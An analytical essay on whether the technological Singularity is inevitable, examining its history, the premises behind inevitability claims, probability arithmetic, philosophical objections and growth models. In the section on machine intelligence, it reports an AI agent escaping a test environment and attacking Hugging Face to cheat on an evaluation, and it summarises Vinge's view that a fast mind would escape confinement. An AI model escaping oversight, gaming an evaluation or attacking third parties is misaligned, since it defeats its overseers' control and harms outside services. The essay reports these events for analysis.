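# Is the Technological Singularity Inevitable? The Premises, the Critique of Determinism, and the Sceptics Who Treat It as a Hypothesis

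## What is the Singularity, and what does it mean to call it inevitable?

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by intelligence greater than that of humans. Most people who write about it expect that intelligence to be artificial (AI), though some expect it to come from enhanced human brains, or from people and computers working so closely that together they outthink any person. They disagree about when the Singularity would happen, how fast it would unfold and whether humanity would survive, but many of them have said that nobody can stop it. This is a stronger claim than saying that a Singularity is possible or even very likely, because people may still be able to prevent a very likely event.

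### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave the conversation one sentence, which does not mention thinking machines, and did not say which of the two men supplied the phrase. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a kind of point at which a function has no limit, finite or infinite, as both mathematicians would have known.

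The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought that someone would more likely than not build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building it early.

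The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. Vinge compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, very intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which seemed to him to concern ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical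 riches.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public, first with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) described a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it permanently transforms human life. Kurzweil expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045, with people merging with their machines, and he kept to both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* in 2024. He bases the dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each advance speeds the next.

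### Three ideas with one name

These writers' predictions differed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, sorted them into three schools and attributed to each a modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The school of accelerating change, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. People therefore underestimate future change when they expect only as much as they have already lived through. The school's strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when particular inventions will arrive.

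Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will be fundamentally different from anything people have known. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as that mind. For example, a person who could always tell where the chess computer Deep Blue would move would be able to play as well as Deep Blue.

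The third school, which Yudkowsky himself favors, is Good's intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that minds far more intelligent than humans quickly follow.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, well past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts the strong event horizon claim by predicting what smarter minds will do. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that those minds would think at the speed of transistors and leave the old curve behind. So nobody can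 consistently call the Singularity inevitable in all three strong senses. Evidence for one claim also does not necessarily support the others. A century of steady improvement in computing supports the accelerating change school but does not settle whether a machine can redesign itself.

The term is still ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", but also described the change as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about accelerating change, and it does not imply an intelligence explosion or a horizon beyond which the future cannot be predicted.

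### Nine versions and a little mathematics

The division into three schools is coarse. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of the term in the literature, and many writers mix them.

| Version | What the word stands for |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of the next technology |
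| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces an intelligence greater than human |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over, for instance posthumans or AI succeeding humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
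| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the Singularity is the moment it starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date |

Each version can also be local (one group or one machine pulls ahead) or global, and can happen on any timescale from that of computers to that of human history.

A single growth equation that Sandberg discusses shows how much some of these differ. Let *X* be the stock of knowledge, and suppose it grows at the rate d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ, where *g* is a positive constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, so the doubling time never changes and *X* is finite at every date. If φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If φ is above 1, *X* becomes infinite at a finite date. With φ = 2, for example, each doubling takes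 half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

An exponential curve therefore has no singular point. Anyone who expects exponential growth and names a year for the Singularity must base that year on something else, such as when machines overtake people. Curves with φ above 1 do reach infinity at a finite date, but Sandberg does not take the infinity literally. He reads it as a sign that some factor missing from the equation will take over near that date and change how the system behaves.

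The survey also includes two models in which growth does not accelerate indefinitely. The first is logistic growth, or the S-curve, d*X*/d*t* = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, where *r* sets the pace and *K* is everything there is to know. The curve looks exponential at first, then flattens towards *K*. In the second, which Sandberg calls linear takeover, machine intelligence rises at a constant rate and passes a fixed human level. Observers who pay little attention to machines until they come near the human range would experience a sudden jump, even though nothing accelerates.

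That last model is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, though the best-known authors' accounts do share all three. Eden also draws a more useful distinction between a scenario in which the superior minds are artificial, which writers mostly fear, and one in which they are amplified human minds, which writers mostly hope for. "The Singularity is inevitable" can therefore be a threat or a promise, depending on which scenario the speaker has in mind.

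### The Singularitarians

The first people to take up the Singularity as a cause came from the Extropian movement, whose mailing list opened in 1991. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. They took their name from "extropy", by which they meant the opposite of entropy. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. Their founder, Max More, kept a glossary of the group's many invented words. In it, More (2001) combined the ideas of acceleration and a horizon, defining the Singularity as a time when humanity's self-guided evolution speeds up so much that nobody can reliably conceive what lies beyond.

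"Singularitarian" was another of these inventions. *Lexicon of Terms*, a later copy of the glossary, credits it to the Extropian Mark Plus in 1991, for anyone "who believes the concept of a Singularity". Yudkowsky took over the word with Plus's consent. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) quoted an older definition, under which a Singularitarian "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity", and replaced it with "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", so belief alone was no longer enough.

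The change of wording matters for inevitability, because nobody can increase the chance of something that is already certain. Yudkowsky seems to have recognised this. His *Principles* distinguish destiny, which happens regardless of what people do, from the Singularity, a natural event that happens because people make it happen. Yet Worley, in *Singularitarian FAQ*, a guide from the same circle, stated flatly that Singularitarians "view the Singularity as inevitable", and gave this as their reason for working on safety. The two positions are compatible if human effort affects when the Singularity comes and how well it goes, but not whether it comes. The *FAQ* also contains a rare defence of infinite progress, a version of the Singularity that Sandberg thought few people, if any, found plausible. Worley imagined an AI that designs a processor twice as fast, moves onto it, and designs the next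 in half the time, which is the same arithmetic as in the φ = 2 case.

The meaning of "Singularitarian" has since broadened. Kurzweil adopted the word for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the forum LessWrong by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, some people now apply it to everyone who predicts a Singularity, and Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". The definition that best fits the movement's history is someone who expects the Singularity and thinks people should act to bring it about well. Transhumanists in general need not expect it. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* commits them to the possibility and desirability of progress, "not its inevitability".

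### Four things "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls the Singularity inevitable may be making any of four claims:

- Certain: "The Singularity will happen."
- Certain if it is technically possible: "If the Singularity can happen, it will."
- Very likely: "The Singularity will almost certainly happen, though it might not."
- Likely unless people act: "The Singularity will probably happen unless governments stop it."

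Worley comes closest to plain certainty, telling readers to care about the Singularity because "it is what is going to happen". But Worley also reports that most Singularitarians agreed that if no Singularity had come by 2030, an existential disaster had probably prevented it. Few people who say "inevitable" mean to rule out an asteroid or a nuclear war, so the claim usually implicitly assumes that no catastrophe happens first.

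Vinge's claim is conditional. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote, because rivals would take up whatever a fearful government gave up. Vinge had doubts about whether it can. Perhaps minds cannot run on machines, or perhaps single neurons compute so much that the hardware of 1992 was ten orders of magnitude too weak. If *T* stands for "a Singularity is technically possible" and *S* for "it happens", the claim is that P(*S* | *T*) = 1. Since *S* cannot happen without *T*, P(*S*) = P(*T*). A reader who agrees with Vinge's conditional but gives machine minds a 60% chance of being possible should give the Singularity 60% too. Later in the same essay, Vinge called the Singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities in technology. The condition is still there in the word "possibilities", but a hurried reader will miss it.

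Calling the Singularity "very likely" is an ordinary forecast. Someone who puts the chance at 95% hasn't said which outcomes make up the other 5%, or whether anyone could make those outcomes more likely. Good's "more probable than not" was a weaker forecast of the same kind.

In the last claim, the probability depends on a choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a Singularity is 90% if nobody intervenes and 20% if governments do, and that governments are as likely to intervene as not. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. Someone who accepts these numbers can truthfully say both "this is coming" and "we can stop it".

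If a worldwide ban permanently prevented people from building superhuman machines that were possible to build, it would refute both the claim that the Singularity is certain and Vinge's conditional. The outcome would count against the 95% forecast, but the odds could still have been right. The person who said "unless governments stop it" would not have been wrong.

Only the two claims of certainty deny that decisions can affect whether a Singularity happens, so only they are inevitability claims. The rest are forms of the Singularity hypothesis, the view that a Singularity may happen, which people hold with some probability and revise in light of evidence. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) gives a cautious version of this hypothesis, that progress in AI, robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology "may lead to" a Singularity.

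Anyone who claims the Singularity is inevitable has to explain why people's decisions would not matter. The usual explanations are technological determinism and teleology. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. Teleology explains a process by the end it is supposedly heading for, as when someone treats superhuman intelligence as the goal of evolution and earlier history as steps towards it.

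"Convergence" can mean that separate technical fields merge, as when genetics comes to depend on computing. It can also mean that separate inventors arrive at the same result, so that stopping one of them would not stop the invention. In 1996, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most sweeping version of the second idea, that all sufficiently advanced cultures end up in the same state. *Lexicon of Terms* records this as the "strong convergence hypothesis".

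## Which premises make the Singularity look inevitable?

Vinge's 1993 essay contains nearly all the reasoning that later writers use when they call the Singularity inevitable, although he never laid it out as a formal argument. Put in order, the premises are:

1. Possibility: people can build machines more intelligent than themselves.
2. Acceleration: technical progress keeps getting faster.
3. Convergence: separate technologies feed one another, so an advance in one field speeds up the others.
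4. Self-improvement: machines more intelligent than people design still better machines, each sooner than the last, and intelligence runs away.
5. Competition: rivalry prevents anyone from stopping.
6. No interruption: nothing else intervenes, such as a nuclear war.

If all six are true, a Singularity will happen.

### Vinge's reasons

Vinge cited computer hardware as evidence of acceleration, because it had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. His case for convergence rests on four routes to superhuman intelligence. Three depend on hardware, so better chips help all three. He also expected AI research and intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to make people smarter, to help each other. Having several routes made him more confident that one would succeed. He thought intelligence amplification would be especially hard to forbid, because he counted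 every better way of finding or sharing information as a small step towards it.

Vinge supported the premise of self-improvement with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals over many generations, while people can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would gain a similar advantage over people, and Vinge saw no reason why they would not use it to create still more intelligent machines. The analogy supports a large jump in speed, but it doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

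Vinge's case for inevitability depends most on competition, because it is his only explanation of why people's decisions would not matter. Someone could accept the premises of possibility, acceleration, convergence and self-improvement and still expect governments to agree not to build the machine. Vinge thought that every advance in automation brings too great an economic, military or even artistic advantage for a ban to hold. He used the same reasoning against safety measures. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before anyone used them. Vinge replied that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out, and that any built-in rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, which competitors would then choose.

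Vinge left the sixth premise unstated.

### His date and his doubts

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like that for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, about four years of that period remain. If it ends without a Singularity, the forecast will have failed, but that would not refute his claim that the Singularity will happen if it can, because that claim has no deadline.

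Vinge meant the "if" seriously. He described a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where participants generally agreed that minds could exist in nonbiological systems but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that existing computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

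Even that last figure need not rule out a Singularity. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, or 20 years. Closing a ten-billionfold gap takes about 33 doublings, or 66 years, which would put parity in the late 2050s. Vinge worried that the doublings would stop. Engineers would need to automate chip design to keep improving hardware, and if machines could not take over that work, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s. People would then have very powerful computers that never "woke up", and would live through both a golden age and an end of progress. So if the possibility premise is false, the acceleration premise may well be false too.

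Vinge argued that people cannot prevent the Singularity but have some influence over how it goes: "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions." He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that the right push may be hard to identify. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in it, but he feared that it would create "a rather sinister elite".

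### Kurzweil, Altman and Suleyman

Kurzweil made acceleration central to the argument. In his 2005 book he extended a trend in hardware into a law covering technology as a whole. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, he presents this law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable and not merely likely. He also holds that a computer that reaches human intelligence will "necessarily soar past it". He kept competition as a secondary premise, arguing in 2005 that only a worldwide totalitarian regime could halt the advance. He dropped Vinge's "if", treating the possibility premise as settled after answering Searle and Penrose, the two critics of machine intelligence whom Vinge had named. His 2024 book keeps the law but applies it mainly to information technology.

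Altman's best-known statement of inevitability comes from *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021): "This technological revolution is unstoppable." He predicted that within decades computer programs would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. He kept the premise of acceleration and a mild form of self-improvement, describing a "recursive loop of innovation" in which smart machines help people make smarter ones. The essay also proposes new taxes on companies and land, so Altman, like Vinge, left people to decide what happens after the technology arrives. Karpf, in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, called the essay "a manifesto of sorts" and doubted that anyone had tested it properly. In 2023 Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued for "unstoppable" from the competition premise, writing that stopping superintelligence, meaning AI far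 more capable than people, would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

In June 2025 Altman wrote as if several of the premises had already come true. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and called researchers' use of AI to build better AI a "larval version" of self-improvement. He also described a form of convergence, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres and robots eventually build other robots. But he wrote that nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence machines can go. In February 2026 he said OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026), but acknowledged in the same speech that such projections could be wrong (Outlook Business, *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside in data centres*).

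His position on competition has changed the most. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman called for "deliberate choices" and for limits on how far AI may exceed people. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Someone who thinks that never building superintelligence is an option cannot think that its arrival is certain. Yet Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which is Vinge's reasoning about rivals. They seem to have given up the view that practically nobody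 can stop the technology, and now think that no company can safely stop alone.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, makes a related argument that doesn't rely on a Singularity. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he predicts a "wave" of AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. He keeps the premises of acceleration and convergence, describing AI as developing extremely fast and changing many other technologies, much as electricity did. His argument doesn't require a runaway, because he is already worried about what he calls artificial capable intelligence, which can carry out complex tasks but is still far from fully general.

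Where Vinge relies on competition, Suleyman makes a broader claim about how technology spreads. He writes that almost every basic technology follows a "seemingly immutable law" by which it gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads everywhere, in a passage reproduced in jd2504's reading notes on *The Coming Wave*. Boston's summary of the book lists the incentives behind this as competition between states, the prospect of enormous profits, and an open research culture. Profits and open publication would keep the technology spreading even if no governments were rivals, so a treaty would do less to undermine this premise than Vinge's.

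Suleyman nevertheless stops short of claiming inevitability. The first chapter of his book is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". *From the Page* (2025), an extract from the book, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage, and says that decisions at the source "can still shape outcomes". *AI's Wave*, a review by Mitcham and Fuchs, quotes his view that people can slow the wave "at least for some period of time and in some areas". Mitcham and Fuchs find many of his proposals naive, and they expect historians of technology to object that the wave metaphor is too simple. I think the bigger problem is that "must" expresses a need, which is no evidence that anyone can achieve containment. The difficulty of containment does not prove that everyone will fail either.

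Suleyman's later statements leave more room for choice. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he rejected the idea of a race and proposed building powerful systems with deliberate limits, mostly for particular fields such as medicine, rather than an unbounded, autonomous one. In September 2026 he was still warning that advanced AI could become a "new silicon species" able to compete with people, according to Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026).

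### Is machine intelligence possible?

The possibility premise has two readings. On the performance reading, a machine could outperform people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. On the consciousness reading, it would also understand what it was doing and have experiences. Vinge combined the two when he wrote of computers that are both "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. The rest of his argument needs only the performance reading, because a company can lose customers to a rival's machine whether or not that machine is conscious.

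The philosopher John Searle attacked the consciousness reading in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, and that running a program therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

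A common reply to Searle is that the room understands Chinese even though the man inside does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot, so that cameras and movement would connect its symbols to the world, or having it simulate a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Searle responded that cameras only supply more symbols, and that simulating a brain does not produce a mind, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. Philosophers still disagree about who is right. Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so if the questions were about chip design, chips built from its answers would work. His argument therefore does not challenge the performance reading. He also never denied that some machine could think, since he regarded the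 brain as a machine.

The physicist Roger Penrose is more of a threat to the Singularity, because he argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that people can do something no computer can. He started from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic has a true sentence *G* that *F* cannot prove. Penrose held that a mathematician can see that *G* is true, so mathematical insight cannot be the output of any such system. He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can imitate, probably one involving quantum physics.

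Critics reply that mathematicians can see only that if *F* is consistent, *G* is true, and *F* can usually prove that conditional too. To know that *G* is true, a mathematician would have to know that *F* is consistent. If *F* were a complete description of the mathematician's reasoning, it would probably be too complicated to check, and since people make mistakes, it might not be consistent. I find this reply convincing. Even if Penrose were right, a machine could lack this kind of insight and still surpass people at engineering. And if the brain uses special physics, engineers might one day build a device that uses it too.

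Colin McGinn, another philosopher, argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that human minds may be unable to grasp how brains produce consciousness, just as some ideas are beyond a rat. On this view, consciousness has a natural explanation that people will never find. If McGinn is right, nobody could design a conscious machine from an understanding of consciousness, or be sure that a machine they had built was conscious. People might still make one by accident or by copying a brain, since conscious brains evolved without anyone understanding consciousness. McGinn's argument also gives no reason to expect a limit on a machine's performance.

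Recent AI results bear on the performance reading. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that AI has already passed the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a computer can converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. In November 2026 OpenAI added that AI was speeding up scientific discovery. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July an agent running on two of the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an industry analyst quoted in that report, objected that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and had set no goals of their own. But a machine that finds a route its makers did not foresee shows the kind of ability the performance reading is about, whoever chose the goal. Results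 like these should make people more confident that machines can outperform them, though they do not show that machines can do so at every task.

None of this shows whether the systems are conscious. Searle assumes that his room passes every behavioural test, so further success on such tests cannot refute his argument. Suleyman argued in August 2025 that companies could soon build AI that seems conscious but isn't, and according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic*, he has since warned that treating AI as conscious could be a huge mistake. The question matters a great deal to Kurzweil, who hopes that people will live on by merging with machines, but it has much less bearing on whether a Singularity happens.

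### Multiplying the premises

An argument with several probable premises can have an improbable conclusion. Suppose someone gives each of the first five premises a 90% chance, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. These figures leave out the sixth premise because the inevitability claim already makes an exception for catastrophes. Including it at the same odds lowers them to 53% and 26%. Vinge's conditional assumes possibility and so needs only the next four premises, which gives 66% or 41%.

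The condition "assuming the earlier ones are true" accounts for premises that are true or false together, like possibility and acceleration in Vinge's gloomy scenario. Without it, multiplying the premises' probabilities would count the same doubt twice.

High confidence in the conclusion requires even higher confidence in each premise. With five equally likely premises, each must be about 99% likely for the conclusion to reach 95%. In 2010, Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own past predictions at 86%, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. If five premises were each 86% likely, the chance that all of them were true would be only 47%. Certainty requires every premise to be certain, so a long-running trend would have to be a law that cannot fail, and a strong incentive would have to be impossible to resist.

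Singularitarians can fairly object that 59% is the chance that every premise is true, and that a Singularity might happen even if one is false. Steady progress without acceleration could still produce superhuman machines, but later. One route might also succeed where another fails. If Vinge's four routes each had an independent 59% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 97%. But the routes are far from independent, because three rely on the same hardware and a worldwide ban might cover several at once, so the figure on these assumptions would lie between 59% and 97%.

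Given unlimited time, even a small yearly chance of a Singularity could make it almost certain. At 1% a year, the total chance would reach 63% after a century and more than 99% after five, and would keep approaching 100%. But this assumes that superhuman machines are possible, since otherwise the yearly chance is zero, and that the yearly chance never dwindles away. Competition is supposed to keep it up. But if governments became so much better at enforcing a ban that the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2% forever.

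## Does technical progress follow a law of acceleration?

Acceleration is the premise of the Singularity with the most supporting data, and Kurzweil formulated that data as a law. Kurzweil (2001) explained the law step by step in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, four years before he published *The Singularity Is Near*.

### A cascade of S-curves

Kurzweil argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces methods that make the next stage faster, and he regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. But he accepts that no single technology improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve and levels off as it nears its limits. Engineers can shrink transistors, for example, only until the features are a few atoms wide, and he expected them to reach that point by 2019. Kurzweil holds that a new technology then takes over and begins its own S-curve from a higher level, and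 that the succession of S-curves adds up to exponential growth.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how much computing $1,000 would buy. The machines used five technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits, and improvement continued through each change of technology. It also sped up, with computing per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil answered, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, that the trend gets clearer as he adds machines. For computing this is a good answer, since the measure stays the same throughout and anyone can add a machine to the chart.

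A cascade of S-curves doesn't have to produce exponential growth. If a new technology arrives every twenty years and can reach ten times the performance of the last, performance grows exponentially, by about 12% a year on average. If each technology added only the same amount as the one before, performance would rise in a straight line. Even tenfold steps would fall behind an exponential if the gaps between them kept getting longer. Kurzweil's law therefore depends on the size and timing of the steps, which he has to take from the historical record.

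He also gives a small model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, because people use computers to design computers. It follows that d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *W*, so both grow exponentially. To explain the shrinking doubling times, he adds *N*, the amount people spend on computing, which itself grows exponentially. Now d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *N* × *W*, and the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which is slower than that, but the equations do lead to a double exponential.)

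The exponential growth follows from the first two assumptions. If new knowledge were harder to find, so that *W* grew at a rate proportional only to the square root of *V*, the same model would give growth proportional to *t*². Spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy forever, so the extra acceleration from *N* has to be temporary.

Critics of exponential forecasts often point out that rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until the food runs out. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the tools it has already produced and the variety of its surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He agrees that matter and energy set some limit to computation, but by his calculations nobody will approach it this century. This is a fair answer about physical limits, but it is less convincing about factories,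 which also need money and electricity.

Kurzweil extends his argument from computing to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to have credited each decade with the rate reached at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) comes to 20,460. If the rate rises continuously within each decade, the total is about 14,800. A bigger problem is that nobody has defined a "year of progress" in a way that would let two people measure it and get the same number, as they can with calculations per dollar.

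### Which kind of growth reaches infinity?

Three formulas come up repeatedly in arguments about the law:

- Exponential: *X*(*t*) = *X*₀e^(*gt*)
- Logistic: *X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀)))
- Hyperbolic: *X*(*t*) = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

In the exponential formula, *X*₀ is the starting amount and *g* is the growth rate. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* uses the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The balance doubles about every 70 years, however large it gets, so it never becomes infinite.

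In the logistic formula, *M* is the ceiling of the S-curve, *t*₀ is the midpoint and α is the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so the curve at first looks exponential.

Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, *t*₀, when the denominator becomes zero. Sandberg's growth equation produces a hyperbola when φ is above 1. When φ = 2, *k* = 1 and the quantity doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Kurzweil's double exponential looks similar on a chart because its doubling times also shrink, but its value is finite on every date. Kurzweil himself writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

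Critics sometimes confuse exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books, starts from Kurzweil's claim that people would repeat the achievements of the twentieth century in fourteen years and then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval until, after fifteen steps and less than three decades, a century's worth of change takes about eight hours, which he calls absurd. But endless halving is hyperbolic growth. If progress speeds up exponentially, doubling its rate every ten years, and the twentieth century equals twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, the successive repeats take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Only the second step is close to a halving. Bess's stronger objection is that exponential growth can end, as in a nuclear chain reaction, where the number of splitting atoms doubles many times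 over until the reaction uses up its fuel or blows it apart.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast is about the number of people on Earth. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

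*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, 87% of the way through the year. The paper gives this date a margin of five and a half years either way.

The curve's value for 2000 is 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − 2000)^0.99. The difference is 26.87, which raised to the power 0.99 is about 26.0, so the value is about 6.9 billion. The table compares such values with United Nations estimates.

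| Year | Years left | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 32.87 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

On 13 November 2026 the curve was infinite, and about 8.3 billion people were alive.

Before it failed, the forecast had an impressive record, with a typical error of about 7% over two thousand years. The forecasters calculated that Charlemagne, given the formula and the population figures of his time, could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve also passed its first real test. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* points out that in 1994, halfway between the forecast and its doomsday, population was still above the predicted level.

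But by 1994 the forecast was wrong about the growth rate. On this curve, the yearly growth rate must be about 1 divided by the number of years left, which in 1994 meant 3%. Actual growth was about 1.5%, down from a peak of roughly 2% in the 1960s. The total still looked right because population had grown faster than the curve in the 1960s and early 1970s, and the slower growth since then had not yet cancelled out the excess. Checking only the total would therefore have missed the law's failure for about twenty years.

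The reason lies in the formula's assumption, made by von Foerster and his colleagues, that people who communicate can band together against nature, so a larger population lives better and grows faster. For most of history this was roughly true, since better farming kept more children alive. In the second half of the twentieth century, people who grew richer increasingly chose to have fewer children, and the world average fell from about five births per woman to a little over two. In the model Alexander (2019) describes in *1960*, more people produce more technology, which supports more people, so the slowdown in births broke the loop.

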